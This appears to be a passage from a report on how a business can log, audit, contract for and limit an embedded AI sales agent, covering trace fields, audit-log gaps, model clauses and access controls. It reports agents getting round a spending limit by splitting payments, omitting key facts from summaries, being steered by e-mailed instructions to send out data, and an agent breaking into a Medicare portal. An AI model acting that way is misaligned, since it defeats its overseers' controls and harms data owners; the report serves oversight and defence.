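A right to see the agent's log helps the distributor only if the log records enough to answer the distributor's questions. To explain the hotel's £1,200 credit, the account manager needs to know who asked for it, what the agent read, which model and instructions were in force, what the agent did and in which system, who approved it and what changed.

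Most of these questions take more than one field to answer. The hotel's e-mail started the run, but the agent acted with the account manager's permissions, so the log should record both. It should give each document's version as well as its name, because the returns policy changed in January. If no person approved the credit note, the log should identify the rule that let the agent proceed and who set that rule.

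A complete record of the (invented) run might look like this:

| Question | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which run? | Run identifier | 4f9a61c2e07b4d3895ac1e6d2b8f7034 |
| | Time | 14 October 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:31 |
| Who asked? | Trigger | E-mail 88213 from the hotel's manager |
| | Permissions used | The account manager's, for e-mail and customer records; token 17, for the finance system |
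| What did the agent read? | Search | "damaged dishwasher returns credit"; 20 passages ranked, five used |
| | Passages in the prompt | Order 20418; returns policy of January 2026; an e-mail quoting the 2025 policy; two earlier e-mails from the hotel; a fingerprint of each |
| | Memory | "Expects generous treatment" |
| | Data from tools | Unit price £3,000; unpaid balance £30,000 |
| Which model and instructions? | Agent | Version 8.3, with instructions version 41 |
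| | Model | Requested: automatic choice. Answered: Model B, September 2026 release, temperature 0.2 |
| What did it do, and where? | Customer records | Set the label "at risk"; inference: 81% likely to leave |
| | Finance system | Issued credit note 5531 for £1,200; accepted at 09:14:22 |
| | E-mail | Sent reply 88219 |
| Who approved? | Approval | No person; rule "credit up to £1,500 needs no approval", set by the IT administrator on 2 June |
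| What changed? | Before and after | Label: blank to "at risk". Balance: £30,000 to £28,800 |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from each passage, and it changes if anyone edits the text. The distributor can therefore use it to check that it has the right version of the policy without keeping another copy in the log, though somebody still has to keep the old version.

This record gives the vendor a short list of inputs it can remove to test whether the £1,200 changes, but it doesn't prove which policy produced that figure. The record ends when the finance system accepts the credit note, so only the finance company's own log would show a later hold on the hotel's orders.

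### The run identifier

The run left records with the customer-records vendor, the model provider, the e-mail provider and the finance company. A shared run identifier links these records. It is a long random number that the vendor's software creates when the run starts and sends with every request. Each platform stores the number with its record of what it did.

W3C's *Trace Context*, a web standard, defines the headers and format for passing this information between systems. One header, traceparent, contains the identifiers of the run and of the step that made the request, so an investigator can reconstruct which step led to which. The Model Context Protocol now specifies how its messages carry the same values. Its maintainers specified the exact names because a developer who used different ones would break the connection between the logs.

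If the finance system drops the identifier, its log still shows a £1,200 credit note at 09:14:22 under the agent's token. The vendor's log shows one a second earlier, so anyone can match the two. But if three hotels complained about the same faulty delivery and the agent issued three £1,200 credit notes within a few seconds, the distributor might be unable to tell which model call led to which credit note.

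More is lost when one agent passes work to another. If the second agent's software assigns a new identifier, the log of the original run ends at the handover and the rest looks like an unrelated job. In the restaurant's dented oven case, a shared identifier would have shown that one e-mail led to both the new customer account and the £500 credit.

As a crude workaround, the agent can write the run identifier into a field that the finance system already keeps, such as the credit note's reference. This works for credit notes but not for reads, which usually have no such field.

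### From a proposal to a common format

Chan and colleagues set out an early version of these ideas in 2024. They examined three measures: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

An agent identifier shows other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It can come with an "agent card" that describes the underlying system, the tools this particular agent can use and the companies responsible for it. Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can pause an action, such as a large payment, until the user confirms it. It doesn't require storing the data, but it catches only problems that are recognisable at the time. Activity logs let people investigate what happened afterwards.

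Chan and colleagues suggested that logs should be more detailed where the risk is higher. They also suggested that both the deployer and the tool provider keep logs, since the deployer's log better shows how a tool affected the agent, and the tool provider's log better shows what the agent did with the tool. They presented these as options that needed more research and did not call for immediate adoption.

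Progress since then has been uneven. A2A agents publish cards, but few agents in Staufer and colleagues' index had stable identifiers that websites could use. Monitoring tools exist, but they have the blind spots that Pandey and colleagues found. There is a common format for logging, but it is still unfinished.

That format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open project that sets standards for recording how software runs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives standard names to the fields in a record of an agent run. A span is the record of one step, and a trace consists of many spans. The fields include the agent's identifier and version, the conversation, the data source, the model requested, the model that produced the response and the temperature setting.

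A vendor can follow these OpenTelemetry conventions and still record none of the text. The prompts and standing instructions are "opt-in" fields, which software leaves out unless somebody turns them on. The provider field can also contain "openai" when another company ran the model, because many companies offer models through an interface copied from OpenAI's. A buyer whose vendor advertises OpenTelemetry support should therefore ask for a sample trace.

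The conventions still have the status "Development", so names can change. In June 2026 the project moved them to a separate repository so that the group working on them wouldn't have to wait for the main release cycle, according to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository had no official release by 21 August.

Software advertised as following the conventions often does so only partly. *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) gives a personal ranking of 13 tools, with products from Microsoft and AWS near the top. Two tools at the bottom replaced the standard field names with their own, and another used the right names but recorded every number as text. When names don't match, a dashboard can show zero without an error message. Groves also warns that one non-compliant layer breaks the whole trace. He works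 for Datadog, which sells monitoring software, but buyers can check his point in their own traces.

### What Microsoft and Salesforce record

Microsoft and Salesforce, two of the largest vendors of embedded agents, log agent activity differently. Microsoft documents an audit log that covers Copilot along with the administrator's other records. Salesforce's *Your Agents Are Getting More Capable. Is Your Observability Tooling Keeping Up?* describes something closer to a full trace for Agentforce, its agent platform.

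| | Microsoft's Copilot audit log | Salesforce's Agentforce session trace |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and replies | Message identifiers, without the text | User input, prompts and final output |
| Retrieved files | Name, location, type of access and whether it succeeded | Citations that highlight the retrieved passage |
| Tool calls | Plugins, with versions, and a sign of any web search | Actions and errors, including those of sub-agents |
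| Model | Name, version and provider | Model calls, with inputs and outputs |
| Reasoning | No field among the common properties | The planner's decisions |
| Storage | 180 days for other companies' AI applications | In Data 360, Salesforce's data platform |
| Export | Spreadsheet file or Azure log table | OpenTelemetry format, in beta |
| Extra cost | None for Copilot; a charge per record for other companies' AI applications | None for tracing; custom dashboards and outside data cost extra |

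Microsoft's log is better suited to questions about access. A security officer could use it to see who accessed the salary spreadsheet through Copilot, but would have to look in the stored conversations to learn what that person asked. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, another Microsoft tool tries to retrieve both the chat text and links to the resources used.

Salesforce's trace is better suited to the account manager's question, because it shows the prompt and the steps between it and the result. Beside the trace, Salesforce also shows a language model's judgements of each session, such as whether the agent resolved the customer's problem. Customers can read and edit the instructions for these judgements, but they shouldn't treat the score as a recorded event.

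A Salesforce customer has to turn on data collection before it can get an agent's trace, and if it wants its own copies, it should export them every day. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* explains that each request returns one session, which must have started within the previous 72 hours. If an agent issued a strange credit note at nine on a Friday morning and somebody noticed on Monday afternoon, it would be too late to export that session this way, though the customer could still look in Data 360.

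Neither log is typical, because most of the agents in the index gave users no detailed trace.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes used a file without recording it in the customer's audit log. Korman is chief technology officer of Pistachio, which sells security training and monitoring. He found the fault by accident while testing a feature of his own product that depended on the log. He reported it at once and later described it in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*.

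Microsoft started trying to reproduce the fault on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot was behaving differently. On 2 August the company told Korman that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. It rated the flaw "important", a level below "critical", and didn't give it a CVE number, the public label security teams use to track vulnerabilities. On 14 August it told him that it had no plans to notify customers.

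Michael Bargury, of the security company Zenity, had pointed to the problem before Korman found it, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Customers' logs may therefore have been incomplete for at least a year.

Microsoft didn't issue a CVE number because the fix would reach customers automatically, leaving them nothing to install. That makes sense for many flaws, but not for a fault in a log, because the fix doesn't restore the missing entries. Suppose a firm investigated a leak in spring 2025, found no sign in the log that a departing employee had opened the files, and closed the case. The firm wouldn't know to look again unless it heard about the fault.

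The number of missing accesses is unclear. Korman believes that any organisation that used Copilot before 18 August 2025 could well have an incomplete log, but he had no access to Microsoft's figures, and his company has a stake in the subject. Neither he nor heise identifies anyone who exploited the gap.

The customer also had no obvious second record to check. When Copilot reads a file for someone, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction instead of the ordinary event for opening a file. Korman thinks this is correct, since the person didn't open the file directly, but it means the usual list of opened files probably wouldn't have shown what was missing from the Copilot entries. A log from the system that holds the data is a much less useful check when the same vendor also runs the agent.

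### Checking that a log is complete

A buyer can test a log by giving the agent known tasks and checking that each one appears in it. The distributor might create 50 harmless documents, have the agent read each one and count the entries. If the log randomly missed 6% of reads, the chance of all 50 appearing would be 0.94^50, or about 4.5%, so finding all 50 would be fairly good evidence against a miss rate that high.

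But few faults are random. A log might miss every read of one file type, or everything a sub-agent does, and a test of 50 similar tasks would never show it. The distributor should vary the files, users and applications, include some tasks that fail, and repeat the test after updates.

Gaps in the log also need checking. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out in a November blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If the distributor's agent performs one known task every morning, a day without an entry for that task means the logging has failed.

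For real work, the distributor can compare the vendor's log with the resource-side log, which is the record kept by the system the agent accessed. For example, the finance system might show 1,000 reads under the agent's token in October, while the vendor's log shows 940.

The distributor should match individual entries before drawing conclusions from the totals. If 20 of the 940 entries have no counterpart in the finance system, then 80 reads are missing from the vendor's log, and the agent has also reported 20 that may never have happened. This example assumes that all 940 match and 60 are missing.

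| Possible explanation | Innocent or worrying? | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The finance system counted a retry as a separate read | Innocent | The same record twice within seconds |
| The vendor's software was refreshing its search index | Innocent | Whether the times fit the index schedule |
| The clocks differ, or entries arrive late | Innocent | The same comparison two days later |
| The vendor's log doesn't cover this kind of read | Innocent if documented | The vendor's list of logged events |
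| Other software uses the same token | Innocent if somebody approved it | Who has the token |
| The agent read records without logging them | Worrying | Whether known tasks show the same gap |
| Another agent used the access | Worrying | Handovers in the vendor's trace |
| Someone stole the token | Worrying | Unfamiliar network addresses and odd hours |
| Someone deleted log entries | Worrying | Gaps in the log's numbering |

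Some gaps in logs are documented. Petri (2024) reported that Microsoft would not begin filling in the accessed-files field for Copilot in meetings until the second half of May that year. A customer that compared records in April would have found entries missing simply because Microsoft was not yet filling in that field.

Suppose 22 of the 60 are retries, 17 are index refreshes and nine fell on either side of midnight on the last day of the month, which leaves 12. If all 12 came at three in the morning from a network address the vendor doesn't recognise, the distributor should revoke the token immediately and investigate afterwards. The Drift case suggests that a log of the agent's own runs might not show a token thief's activity.

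This comparison works best for actions such as issuing credit, which have to happen in the other system. It works badly for retrieval, because the agent searches the vendor's index. The e-mail provider may have a record of the hotel's thread being copied last week but none of the agent using it this morning. For those reads, the distributor has only the vendor's log.

A complete list of reads can reveal a problem. The experts whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed considered over-thoroughness among the most useful warning signs. A system is over-thorough when it does far more than its task requires. An agent that opened 400 personnel files to answer a question about dishwashers would deserve attention even if the log listed every read.

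### Tamper-evident logs

A buyer might also worry that someone will alter the log after a dispute begins. Tamper-evident logging makes such changes detectable by linking each record to the one before it. If r_n is the nth record and H is the function that computes a fingerprint, the fingerprint stored with that record is

h_n = H(r_n, h_(n−1)).

Suppose the vendor changes record 500 so that the credit note is for £200 instead of £1,200. This changes the record's fingerprint and every later one, because each fingerprint is computed partly from the one before. The vendor could hide the change by recomputing the whole chain, so the method works only if somebody else has a fingerprint from before the change. The vendor could send the distributor the latest fingerprint every evening. It is a few dozen characters long and reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it lets the distributor prove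 it if the vendor later rewrites or deletes any of that day's records.

The chain links only the records that exist. If the agent reads a file and the software never writes an entry, record 501 still follows record 500 and every fingerprint is correct. A tamper-evident version of Copilot's log would have had the same gap, even though its fingerprints could prove that nobody had changed the log afterwards.

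The buyer can detect an event that the agent's software never recorded only if something outside that software counts it. For example, the finance system could number each request as it arrives. If the vendor's log skipped from request 499 to 501, the distributor would know to ask about request 500.

### What a perfect log would still leave out

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that software agents can automatically keep detailed records of their activities, which arguably makes their actions easier to follow than those of human agents. It also calls these software agents black boxes, and a complete record of actions doesn't explain why the model chose them.

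The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably fill this gap, because it is also model output and may omit something that affected the result. Suppose the reasoning for the credit note is "the January policy allows 10%". If the vendor removed the memory note "expects generous treatment" and the amount fell to £600 in 45 of 50 repeated runs, the memory note clearly affected the amount, even though the reasoning never mentioned it. Written reasoning is useful as a list of possible causes to test, but the distributor shouldn't give it to the hotel as the explanation.

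Storing full logs costs little for an agent like the distributor's, though vendors may object that it is expensive. If a run makes eight model calls with 15,000 tokens each, its text takes up roughly half a megabyte, so 50,000 runs a year come to about 25 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. The cost is more serious for a vendor serving many customers. Kavathekar's *Architecting AI Agent Auditing Systems in Agentforce* describes a Salesforce system that handles 20 million model interactions a month for 500 large customers.

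Having people read the logs would cost more than storing them. At ten minutes per trace, reading all of the agent's 200 daily runs would take 33 hours a day. The distributor would have to let software pick out unusual runs, such as those involving large credits, and have someone read those along with a small random sample.

Full logs also create a new store of confidential information. Grafana's *Data handling and privacy*, the documentation for a product that stores such records, lists the vendor's standing instructions, all messages, and tool inputs and results among the data the product keeps. For the distributor, that would include the colleague's remark about her sick leave and any password sent by e-mail, so a thief who reached the log might not need to break into the mailbox to get them.

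The distributor can reduce this risk by separating the text from the rest of the record. IT staff could see the times, actions, versions and fingerprints of every run, while the text stays encrypted until two people agree to open it for a particular dispute. Chan and colleagues suggest similar limits, with some users seeing only totals and others having to give a compelling reason for each record they request. The distributor can also delete the text sooner than the other fields, subject to any legal minimum and to how long customers have to bring a dispute.

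The log would also let managers monitor the staff who use the agent. It would show when each sales representative started work, how often she asked for help and what she asked, and a manager could easily use this to rank the representatives. Chan and colleagues warn that information about agents may amount to information about their users. If staff expect their manager to read every question, they may ask the awkward ones through a personal chatbot account, where the distributor has no log. The distributor would do better to restrict the log to security, errors and disputes, tell staff so, and record who opens it.

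## What can a buyer get by contract, and what can it control on its own?

No law makes the vendor of an ordinary sales agent hand over the agent's log, so the distributor has to negotiate for it in the contract, along with most of the other information it lacks. But the distributor doesn't need the vendor's agreement to limit what the agent does, because the agent can use the mailbox and the finance system only through access the distributor granted.

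### Promises the buyer can check

A clause does little good if the buyer can't tell when the vendor breaks it. These sample wordings, all invented, show the difference:

| Unknown | Weak wording | Stronger wording | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | "The agent uses relevant business content." | "On request, the vendor supplies every passage in a run's prompt within two working days." | A test document that the agent used is missing |
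| Model | "We may update our models at any time." | "Each run's record names the model version. The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new one." | The log names a version that no notice announced |
| Inferences | "We handle insights responsibly." | "The agent stores conclusions about customers only in fields the buyer can view and delete." | A deleted label about a fictitious customer affects a later answer |
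| Training | "We may use data to improve our services." | "Nobody trains a model on the buyer's data. An auditor may inspect the training sources." | The auditor finds the data |
| Sub-processors | "We work with trusted partners." | "The vendor lists every company that receives the data and gives 30 days' notice of additions." | A trace or audit shows an unlisted company |
| Logs | "Logs are available on request." | "The buyer can export every tool call within an hour, and for 12 months." | The buyer's daily test task is missing |
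| Testing | "Customers may evaluate the service." | "The vendor provides a test tenant that runs the live version." | The two tenants' logs name different versions |
| Incidents | "We report confirmed breaches promptly." | "The vendor reports a suspected incident within 24 hours and later supplies a dated timeline." | The timeline shows a delay |
| Stopping | "Support can help you disable the agent." | "An administrator can stop any agent within one minute." | A drill takes longer |
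| Deletion | "We delete data under our retention policy." | "Within 30 days of exit, the vendor deletes all copies and lists each store with the date." | A store named in earlier traces is missing from the list |

Most of the stronger wordings require the vendor to produce a record that the distributor can check against another source. If the log shows version 9 of a model and the last notice was for version 8, the distributor has evidence of a breach without knowing how the model works. The notice clause needs an exception for urgent security fixes, which the vendor should install immediately and report the next day.

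A buyer still needs an auditor to check the vendor's promises on training and deletion. Strong wording at least keeps the vendor from claiming that a right to "improve" the product includes training. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* warns that older contracts leave room for this claim.

The contract should also state what happens if the vendor breaches it. A small buyer is unlikely to sue over a late notice, but it could use a right to leave early and recover the unused part of its fee.

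### Model terms from the EU and Australia

Governments have published fuller versions of such clauses for their own purchases. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) follows the AI Act closely, though it carries a disclaimer that it isn't the Commission's official position. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)* is for Australian government bodies that buy AI as an online service, including off-the-shelf products.

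| | EU high-risk clauses | Australian cloud template |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The documentation describes outside components | The vendor may use only a model the buyer has approved |
| Explaining one result | Optional | Optional |
| Use of the buyer's data | Only to perform the contract, unless an annex allows more | The vendor must keep inputs and outputs out of AI systems, unless the contract says otherwise |
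| Suppliers | The documentation describes their part | The buyer can investigate a supplier and have it removed |
| Logs | The vendor hands them over at the end; live access is optional | The buyer has access throughout the contract |
| Testing | In the buyer's own environment, on request | The buyer may test the system |
| Incidents | The vendor reports corrective action if the system breaches the clauses | The vendor immediately reports a known or suspected incident or hazard |
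| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | A circuit breaker that the buyer can operate |
| Deletion | On request, with evidence if the buyer demands it | On request or at the end, with evidence on request |

Australia's terms are better on logs. Under the EU clauses without the optional live access, the distributor might not get the record of the hotel's credit note until a three-year contract ended. But the EU clauses are better on testing, because a test in the distributor's own environment could show that a large credit note stops a delivery.

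The EU clauses also allow one audit a year, plus another after any "substantial modification". The buyer pays its auditor, and also pays the vendor a reasonable fee unless the audit finds a breach. A government department might accept that cost, but for the distributor an audit could easily cost more than the agent.

A change counts as a substantial modification only if it affects compliance with the clauses or alters the system's purpose. A new model might formally do neither and still result in a different returns policy. The distributor's notice clause should therefore list the changes that require notice, such as a new model, new standing instructions or a new tool.

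The Australian approval clause works best if the buyer names a model version, not just the model's maker. Buyers should also check the clause's cross-references. In version 1 of the template, the approval clause for off-the-shelf products refers to clause numbers in the set for custom systems, which buyers of off-the-shelf products are instructed to delete.

For AI that isn't high-risk, such as the sales agent, the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a light version. According to the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map*, which compares the two versions article by article, the light version keeps the logging duties but has no audit section. It also makes the duty to explain individual decisions standard, whereas the high-risk version makes it optional. Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases to fall under the light version in *No meaningful progress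 on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, his criticism of an earlier edition.

None of these terms helps if the buyer signed its contract before the agent existed. Australia has a separate set of model clauses, which buyers can also use for software with AI built in, according to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327*. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* recommends that agencies include at least the duty to give notice of AI use in every contract for goods or services. Such a clause in the distributor's original software contract would have required the vendor to disclose the sales agent to the distributor.

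### What vendors accept

Vendors' usual terms are a long way from these models. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, reports figures from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts:

- 92% of the AI contracts gave the vendor rights to use data beyond what the service needed, compared with 63% in the wider market.
- 17% included a warranty that the product would match its documentation, compared with 42% of ordinary online software contracts.
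- 88% capped the vendor's liability, compared with 81%.

Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts were in the sample. The 92% covers any data use beyond delivering the service, so it may include fairly harmless statistics as well as model training.

Large customers can get better terms. Shelkey writes from his own legal practice in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) that sophisticated buyers are pushing for audit rights and performance warranties. Vendors resist some of these, but he sees this slowly changing in deals where AI does critical work. ThoughtRiver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a contract-software company, lists limits on training, audit rights and notice of incidents as becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for an AI's false statements as still in dispute.

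Neither source gives figures on how often contracts follow this pattern, but it is plausible because exporting a log costs a vendor less than guaranteeing every credit note. A buyer with little bargaining power should therefore ask for information before it asks for guarantees.

Many buyers never negotiate. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024), a study based on interviews with city employees, found that cheap and free AI tools often fell below the price at which a city's purchasing rules applied. The cities then accepted the vendor's terms unchanged. They also had to sign contracts before they could try paywalled products, and several employees regretted the terms after problems appeared. One city had trouble reaching its vendor and found that its contract allowed only five support calls. A kitchen-equipment distributor could probably end up with similar terms,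 especially if the agent comes at no extra charge.

Buyers can gain some leverage by jointly asking vendors the same questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a 23-question form for AI vendors that more than 300 public bodies use. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people who write or use them. Governments wanted to use the forms to vet products, but vendors often treated them as marketing or as a low-risk formality. The answers often lacked the detail on design and testing that a buyer would need.

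The coalition's review mostly checks that a form is complete, so a wrong answer stated confidently could pass. Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting a conversation. The distributor could start one by asking the vendor to demonstrate an answer from the form on a real run.

A small firm could ask for features that the vendor already provides to banks, because switching on an existing log export costs much less than building one. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands can prolong negotiations or make them fail. The firm might do best to press for log export, notice of changes and a ban on training on its data when its contract comes up for renewal.

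### SOC 2, ISO/IEC 42001 and component lists

Instead of a contract clause, a vendor may offer a certificate, usually a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the vendor's controls. The report always covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months to a year.

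The distributor should check which systems and dates the report covers. If the report covers the year to March and the agent arrived in an April update, the accountant did not examine the agent. The report may also exclude the model provider's controls. The distributor should read its lists of failed tests and of controls that customers must operate themselves.

Even a report in which the accountant found no problems is evidence only about the vendor's controls. It might show that the vendor removed former employees' access on time in all 25 cases sampled, but it wouldn't show how the agent makes its choices.

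ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for the systems organisations use to manage AI. A certificate shows that an outside body checked the organisation's policies, responsibilities and ways of assessing risk, within a stated scope. An optional clause in the Australian template requires the vendor to have such a system and to provide evidence of it within ten business days of a request. Because the certificate covers the management system, one certified vendor's agent could still be less careful than another's.

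An AI component list, or bill of materials, names the models, software and sometimes data sets in a product. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends one as evidence of where an agent's software came from. If researchers find a flaw in a component, the buyer can quickly check whether its agent is affected. However, the buyer can learn little from the list about how the agent will behave. Two distributors could have agents with identical lists and get different credit notes because only one kept the old returns policy in its e-mails.

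To learn how a particular agent behaves, the distributor needs to test it on the distributor's own work and review records of actual runs. In the webcast hosted by SC Media, Demi Ben-Ari of Panorays also recommended reassessing a vendor whenever it adds AI features, permissions or connections, instead of waiting for the yearly assessment.

### The Medicare portal

An incident clause protects only the vendor's customers. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

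Australia wasn't the buyer of that agent, so a better contract would have made no difference. Australia's own contract template would require a vendor to report such an incident immediately, but only if the vendor had signed it. A legal duty to warn the owner of any system an agent breaks into could have helped, as could monitoring the portal itself.

The distributor could be in the same position if a stranger's agent got into its finance system. When it is a customer, it should make sure the clause covers more than leaks of personal data. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's unauthorised transaction may not count as a reportable data breach, and that investigating the transaction may depend on a contractual right to the vendor's technical records.

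### One employee's approval at Vercel

A break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, began with an AI tool that Vercel hadn't bought. One of its employees used the tool, made by a small company called Context.ai. According to Trend Micro, malware infected Context.ai in about February 2026. In March, Context.ai blocked an intruder in its cloud account, but it later emerged that the intruder had probably also obtained some users' access tokens.

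According to Vercel's (2026) security bulletin, the attacker next took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached Vercel's internal systems. The attacker then read some customers' environment variables, which are settings that an application reads when it runs.

Vercel called these variables "non-sensitive" because of how customers had marked them. The variables could still contain passwords and keys, so Vercel told the affected customers to replace those credentials. It also warned that deleting a Vercel account wouldn't be enough, because a stolen key might still give access to other systems. Vercel published the bulletin on 19 April and closed the incident on 16 October.

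Context.ai said that Vercel was not its customer, according to The Hacker News' *Vercel Breach Tied to Context AI Hack* (2026). Vercel therefore had no company contract in which to demand security tests or prompt notice. The victims of the Salesloft Drift thefts, by contrast, had chosen to connect the product to their systems.

A firm can prevent much of this by requiring an administrator's approval before employees can give outside applications access to work accounts. The major business e-mail services offer this setting. The administrator should also review old approvals, because blocking new ones leaves existing tokens working. Vercel suspected that the wider compromise had affected hundreds of Context.ai's users across many organisations, and it published the application's identifier so that others could look for it.

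If blocking leaves employees waiting three weeks for an answer, they may paste the same e-mails into a personal account. OpenAI makes a similar point about controls that obstruct legitimate work. The distributor could reduce the temptation by answering requests within a day or two.

### Limits the distributor can set itself

The sales agent reads e-mail with the account manager's permissions, including those she no longer needs. The distributor could give the agent its own account that can open only the complaints mailbox and the relevant customer records. The e-mail provider's log would then show the agent's activity separately from hers, and the IT administrator could cut off the agent without locking her out.

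Narrow permissions also protect the distributor against unannounced updates. If the vendor adds a tool that can change customers' bank details, the tool will fail unless the agent's token allows that change.

OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the task and the system involved. A thief who steals a 90-day token may have up to 90 days to use it, compared with an hour for a one-hour token. But many connectors also store a longer-lived refresh token, which they use to get new access tokens automatically. If the thief steals both, the one-hour limit may give little protection. The distributor can choose the token's lifetime only if the finance company offers that setting, but it can usually revoke the connection and create a new one every month.

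A new agent could start by reading records and drafting actions without carrying them out. After a month, the distributor could compare the drafts with what its staff did. The agent can't issue a wrong credit note during this trial, but it still reads confidential e-mails, and requiring approval for its replies can't undo that.

The Frontier Model Forum describes a dangerous combination that some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. The sales agent has all three, so an attacker could obtain confidential records by e-mailing it instructions to send them. The distributor could remove the third by letting the agent draft replies but not send them, or limit it by allowing replies only to addresses already in the customer records.

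The distributor should also set spending limits in the finance system, which enforces them whatever the agent concludes. The distributor's current rule lets the agent issue credit notes of up to £1,500 without approval. At 200 runs a day, issuing one credit note for the full amount on each run would give away £300,000 daily.

A smaller limit per credit note wouldn't fully solve this. Forrester's *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?* describes an agent that gets round a $1,000 limit by splitting a $5,000 payment into five. One remedy is to tie the limit to the invoice, so that the system accepts only one payment per invoice. The distributor could allow £500 of credit per order and £2,000 a day in total, and send anything above either limit to a person for approval. The hotel's £1,200 would then have needed approval.

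Human approval works only if the approver has the relevant facts. Forrester describes an agent that recommends a supplier to a manager based on price, delivery and past dealings but omits a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The account manager should therefore read the hotel's e-mail and the January policy herself instead of relying on the agent's summary.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals people click through can create an illusion of oversight. If an agent issues credit in 30 runs a day and only five exceed the approval limit, a reviewer has time to read all five. If the agent also asked for approval of every label and e-mail, the reviewer would probably stop reading the requests within days.

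The distributor also needs to practise stopping the agent. OpenAI explains that stopping a task may leave its tokens valid, while revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way. The IT administrator could run this drill every three months:

1. Start a harmless task that reads a test invoice every minute.
2. Stop the agent in the vendor's software and note how long it takes.
3. Revoke the token in the finance system.
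4. Try the token again and confirm that the finance system refuses it.
5. Look for waiting jobs and for other software that has stopped working.

The last step often matters most. Staff may hesitate to revoke the agent's token in an emergency if the invoicing software also uses it, which is another reason to give the agent its own token.

### Does each duty fall on a company that can perform it?

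Vendors and AI developers describe security as a shared responsibility. OpenAI says the company operating an agent platform should protect the service and the credentials it stores, and keep tenants separate. The customer decides who may use the agent, what it can access and when it needs approval, and remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this division because it sells agents, but the customer does make most of those decisions.

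The Frontier Model Forum argues that guidance should match what each company controls. It expects "deployers" to isolate agents, limit their access, watch for odd behaviour and, where appropriate, keep audit logs. The 2026 framework from Singapore's IMDA also recommends limiting an agent's access and autonomy from the start, with checkpoints for human approval. But when an agent is embedded, the Forum uses "deployer" to mean the vendor, while IMDA uses it to mean the distributor. A contract that assigned a duty to "the deployer" could therefore leave each company expecting the other to perform it.

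The division works for some duties better than for others:

| Duty | Who can perform it | What that company needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full trace | Vendor | Little, for steps in its own software |
| Limit the agent's access | Distributor | Sufficiently fine permission settings from each platform |
| Limit spending | Distributor | A finance system that can add up an agent's credit notes |
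| Require approval | Distributor | A vendor setting that pauses the agent, or a limit in the other system |
| Reassess the agent after a change | Distributor | Notice from the vendor |
| Test with malicious e-mails | Both | A safe test tenant |
| Explain a disputed result | Distributor | The trace |

The distributor can perform the duties that depend on access largely by itself. But it can't reassess a change it hasn't heard about or explain a credit note without the trace, so assigning it those duties is unfair unless the vendor must supply the information. OpenAI advises customers to find out what evidence a platform operator can provide, but the operator may refuse. The distributor's contract should therefore pair these duties with duties for the vendor, such as announcing the changes that the distributor must review.

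### When the vendor refuses

Suppose the distributor asks for the prompts behind each credit note, 30 days' notice of new models and a ban on training on its data. The vendor agrees to the ban. Instead of advance notice, it offers a web page that lists changes after they happen. It refuses to release prompts to a customer of this size.

The distributor can accept that for work where a mistake does little harm and is easy to see. If the agent summarises a sales call badly, the sales representative who was on the call can correct the summary without seeing the prompt.

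The distributor should give the agent narrower access for credit notes, so that it suggests an amount and the account manager checks and enters it. Suppose staff spend ten minutes on each of 30 credit requests a day, or five hours in all. If checking and entering the suggested amount takes three minutes, the work takes an hour and a half. The distributor still saves 70% of the time it hoped to save, and a person who has read the policy can explain the amount to the hotel.

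The distributor should decline the feature if it would have to explain a result and couldn't. For example, if the agent ranks job applicants and the vendor won't release the reasons for a ranking, the distributor can't get them by adding a spending limit or an approval button. It should also decline if the agent needs far more access than the job justifies and the vendor won't let customers reduce it.

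The distributor can stop the agent from issuing credit notes without waiting for the vendor to build a setting. The IT administrator can revoke the agent's token for the finance system right away, and the account manager can issue the next credit note herself.
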